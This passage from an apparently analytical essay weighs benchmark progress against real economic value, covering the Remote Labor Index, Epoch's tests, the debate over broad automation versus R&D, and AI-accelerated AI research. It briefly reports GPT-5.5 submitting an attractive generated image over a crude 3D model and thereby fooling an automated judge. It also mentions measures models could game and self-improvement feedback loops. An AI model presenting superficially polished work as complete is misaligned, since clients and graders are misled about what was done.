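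The ECI's S-curve gives a rough idea of the timing. If each requirement behaved like a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and ECI scores kept rising by 14 points a year, a model would take about eleven months to go from 35% to 65% on each requirement. At that point, it would still have only about a 1% chance of producing usable work. After another 20 months, it would reach 95% on each requirement, and 60% of its work would be usable.

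Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will probably fail several of them at once. For the same average score, this leaves more of its other attempts free of errors. If every attempt met either all the requirements or none, an average of 65% would mean that 65% of the work was usable. Epoch's results are far from that extreme, since the leaders averaged 65% but produced no work that Epoch would have accepted unchanged.

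A test of sales work shows the same gap at higher scores. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports that the company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models averaged between 85% and 91%, but they fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. A model would get similar results if each task had about nine independent requirements and it had an 88% chance of meeting each one. Rox designed the benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

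### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs collected the projects. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit.

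When the index came out, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best rate therefore rose about sixfold in less than a year, from 6 projects to 38. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate may be higher now.

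Some of the rise may come from a better setup. In the newer tests, each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because it costs more to run. These changes make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved. They matter less to a client, who could use the same setup and cares only about the result.

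The project also shows why easy grading is a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted far too much work from newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human rate.

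One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which current AI agents are still weak at using. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to show which of two AI models is better, but not whether either is ready for paid work.

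### How long the gap might last

If real work is simply harder than benchmarks, the gap might be a delay rather than a lasting barrier. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes a "messiness tax", in which messy conditions may divide the length of task a model can handle by a constant factor without slowing its growth. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, such as Ho's publishing task, and they double about twice a year. Making up that difference would take five to seven doublings, so this kind of work would be about three years behind.

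Ho notes that the growth rate for these tasks is about the same as for METR's main results, which supports the idea. But it may not hold for work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. Models need only minutes for some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. If task length doesn't determine what models can do, we can't use a trend in task length to predict when they will be able to do the tasks they still fail at.

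Learning on the job could matter more. A new employee who gets forty comments on a first article should need fewer on the next. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* reports little evidence that models improve at a complex board game when they play it repeatedly. A model given a new hire's context may therefore keep performing like one, at least until someone writes better instructions for it.

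### How far Epoch's tests generalise

Eleven tasks are too few to rule out occasional success. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of Remote Labor Index tasks to the required standard, and a model with that success rate on tasks like Epoch's would fail all 11 about 15% of the time. A model with a 24% success rate would fail all 11 about 5% of the time. Epoch's results are therefore compatible with AI doing a modest share of similar work without help.

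The tasks also come from a single research institute, whose staff set the standard and grade the work. Another employer might be happy with a chart that Epoch finds cluttered. People who use the models for other things can form a better impression of them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick still finds important gaps within many tasks, and notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Mollick's assessment is compatible with Epoch's, because a model can do most parts of a task very well and still fail to finish it to an employer's standard.

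The ban on human help is probably the biggest limitation for anyone interested in economic value. A rubric score of 65% can mean a large saving of time or none, depending on how hard the mistakes are to find and fix. Suppose that a task with ten requirements takes an employee five hours, checking an AI's draft takes one hour, and correcting each failure takes half an hour. With a draft that meets 65% of the requirements, the employee finishes in two hours and 45 minutes, a saving of 45%. If each correction took an hour and a half, the employee would need more than six hours and would finish sooner without the draft. Ho's article was closer to this second case.

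### From ECI points to revenue

Burnham hopes researchers will eventually be able to convert ECI points into revenue. Nobody appears to have published such a conversion, and there are good reasons to expect it to be difficult.

The ECI's scale was not designed to measure economic value. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Researchers could still use sales data to estimate what each point is worth, but the amount may vary along the scale.

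In the example with ten requirements and a slope of 0.1, the value of a five-point ECI gain would depend on where the model started. The share of usable work would rise by about 5 percentage points if the model started at 65% on each requirement, 16 points if it started at 85%, and 4 points if it started at 99%. A company's revenue would depend on how many of its customers' tasks were at each of these starting levels, as well as on prices, competition and the cost of running the model.

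Past data may not show whether benchmark gains predict economic value. The ECI and AI companies' sales have both risen quickly, so the two would correlate even if something else, such as easier access to the models, had caused much of the growth in sales. Comparing models released at about the same time would help, but customers also choose models for price, speed and reliability.

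## Whether economic value comes from broad automation or from single breakthroughs

An AI company's revenue depends on which tasks its models can do, as well as how well they do them. AI might create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, or by making a few discoveries, such as new drugs or better AI, that are worth more than a lot of routine work. The answer affects which benchmarks are worth watching. If ordinary jobs matter most, progress on office tasks should predict economic value better than progress on research mathematics.

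Leaders of AI companies often emphasise the discoveries AI could make. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, has said that AI's impact on scientific progress could "surpass everything else". Three former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, instead expect most of the value to come from broad automation. Erdil and Barnett argued this in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development).

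Some of these researchers also had a commercial interest in the question. In April 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and a third former Epoch researcher launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). Mechanize builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents, starting with software because a program can grade code. The essay advises AI companies that automating ordinary work will be more profitable than building AI that excels at scientific reasoning, and Mechanize would gain if they took that advice. Google has since hired much of the team. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026), and Erdil now works there too.

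### The argument for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett first estimate how much R&D has contributed to past growth. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Government statisticians attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to R&D by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public R&D, based on a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. R&D therefore accounts for 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means that workers had more equipment.

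The 20% figure is calculated correctly, but R&D's share of growth depends on what one counts. R&D accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. But firms also buy some of their equipment because new technology makes it worth having. In the standard growth model, once investment has caught up, a productivity gain raises output per worker by the original gain divided by labour's share of output (about 0.6). By that measure, R&D contributed 0.4/0.6, or 0.67 percentage points, which is 35% of the growth, well above 20% but still a minority.

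Erdil and Barnett also compare the effects of doubling labour and doubling R&D. They use an elasticity of 0.6 for labour, so doubling it would raise output by 52%. Their elasticity for R&D is about a fifth of that, so doubling it would raise output by only 9%. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

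However, doubling all labour takes far more AI than doubling research labour, because the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. If AI could supply extra labour worth only 5% of US wages, spreading it across the economy would raise output by about 3%. Concentrating it in research could double the research workforce and eventually raise output by up to 9%, if laboratories and equipment kept up. Research may therefore be the better use of AI for society while AI labour is scarce. Erdil and Barnett would reply that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, so AI companies would still earn more from ordinary work.

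The essay's other main claim is that research jobs are hard to automate. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. The rest involve work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations. They conclude that to fully replace a researcher, an AI would need to pursue goals independently, work with images and physical objects, and keep track of long projects. Such an AI could also do most other jobs, which together are worth much more than research.

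### Why automation could speed up growth

If AI only did existing jobs more cheaply, it would make the economy richer once and then stop. Erdil and Besiroglu explained why the effect could be much larger in a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. A common simplified description of the economy is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is productivity. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only 32%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32%, so a country can't keep growing fast just by investing more.

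AI that can do any job removes this limit, because a country can then get more labour by buying more chips. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which pays for the next doubling. If a larger economy also becomes more productive, because firms learn from experience and spread good ideas, output more than doubles each time and growth speeds up. Erdil and Barnett think growth could become ten times as fast as today, or faster. The 2023 review considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and concluded more cautiously that such growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

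Epoch's GATE model simulates this loop. Investment pays for chips and better software, which increase the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of AI workers that can run. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to automate all work, so users of the model have to assume a figure. GATE calculates automation directly from computing power, so this assumption has to cover all the uncertain steps from computing power to benchmark scores to usable work.

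### Bottlenecks

Automating part of the economy may do much less than automating all of it. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, and no task can replace another. If AI does a share f of the work for free, people can move to the remaining tasks, and output rises to 1/(1 − f) times its old level.

| Share of work that becomes free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
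| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Under these assumptions, a breakthrough in one narrow kind of work adds little, and most of the gains come near the end. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles output, as does automating the first half of all work. In a real economy, people and firms can partly switch between tasks and products, so early automation would be worth more than in the table and the last few tasks would matter less.

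This formula leaves out the main reason for automating research, which is to do more research. AI that improves AI could in principle set off a feedback loop, in which better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the software again. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Earlier Epoch work found it about as likely as not if progress depended only on research effort, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments.

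The strength of this limit depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If researchers and computing power started out equally important, a standard formula with that value would limit research to five times its original speed, however many AI researchers were added. An elasticity of 1 or more would remove this ceiling, so the argument against a feedback loop depends heavily on the borrowed figure.

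### Objections to the argument

Critics reply that AI research could be automated early even if medical research is not, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers. AI researchers are also highly paid, so they would be among the first people worth replacing if capable AI agents were expensive to run. The work requires less reliability than surgery does, because a research team can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one. AI companies also know the job, have records of how their own staff do it, and face little regulation when they automate it.

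These are strong points, and the essay's list of medical tasks doesn't address them. They suggest that AI research could be automated first and then speed up the automation of everything else. But they don't refute the essay's claim about total value, because AI research employs few people.

Another objection is that output is a poor measure of what discoveries are worth. A cure for cancer could give people many more years of life, but if most of them were retired, it might add little to output. Barnett responded that the essay did not say technological progress was unimportant. A new drug also depends on factories, infrastructure and ordinary workers, so automating their work would speed up medical progress too. Barnett's more precise claim was that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating other labour would.

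This definition makes the claim easier to test, but part of the objection still holds. If a year of life is worth more than the goods a person produces in it, R&D could be the most valuable use of AI without being the largest source of output.

### Evidence from 2026

The clearest breakthroughs have come in mathematics. Within a few years, AI went from struggling with arithmetic to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The solution took 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's expectation that AI would transform ordinary work before it transformed research. However, unlike much other research, mathematics needs no laboratory, and its proofs can be checked step by step. Even a famous proof may bring in no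 revenue. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that AI can ask important new questions.

AI research offers a more direct test, because Erdil and Barnett thought automating it was unlikely to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale Epoch had proposed, from no AI to full autonomy.

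By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude's ratings of its own role may be too generous, and the 26% is a share of tasks rather than of value. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and for free but hadn't helped with the rest, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 35%.

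An outside estimate is higher. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Under the bottleneck formula, doubling the pace would require freeing half of the work. The two figures are compatible because Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead.

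METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't fully check the conclusion. Still, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in the next year.

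Spending inside AI companies also suggests that research is a valuable use of AI. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At the August rate, each would use more than $1.7 million a year over 250 working days. But OpenAI funds this research in the hope of selling better models, so the research's eventual value depends on what customers can do with them.

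The effects on ordinary jobs are much less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Erdil and Barnett expected highly visible waves of job losses before AI had transformative effects. Those waves haven't come yet, although AI research already seems to be speeding up.

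### Patel's case that AI research comes next

Patel, who invested in Mechanize, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away.

In mathematics, AI does well on clearly defined problems that reward persistence and connections between distant fields. Mathematicians value solutions to these problems partly for the understanding they bring, so solving a long list of conjectures is only part of their job. AI companies care mainly about whether a new method makes their models better, which they can measure. Patel therefore thinks AI's current strengths will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

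In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel replies that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. Automated research might compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

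Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. But a model's loss in predicting text is a poor guide to particular skills, and the Automation Reports show how much a model can improve on general measures without producing work an employer would accept. Patel's argument works only if the next gains in general ability also enable models to produce such work.

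Even if Patel is right, Erdil and Barnett could also be right that broad automation will produce most of the value. Faster AI research would make that automation happen sooner. Gains on AI research benchmarks would then be an earlier sign of it, but tests of ordinary work would be better for estimating how much value AI had already produced.

### How the forecasts have moved

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to enable AI to act independently over long periods. Erdil and Besiroglu discussed a timeline of about three decades to human-level AI in an interview with Patel that year.

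In November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This question is not identical to the earlier one, but full automation is probably the harder milestone, so Erdil's forecast has moved at least 15 years earlier in less than two years. It is now at the late end of the range Barnett gave in 2025.

Erdil remains sceptical of a sudden feedback loop, giving it a 10–20% chance within three years. Patel summarises this as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil attributes most of the difference to disagreement over how far AI could improve its own software without more chips or data, a question the essay addressed with evidence from manufacturing.

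These are personal forecasts by people who have left Epoch. Its current researchers have tended to ask narrower questions. Ho, for example, estimated when AI could do three tasks from Ho's own job. Erdil has also made some predictions that are easier to check than a date in 2040. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.
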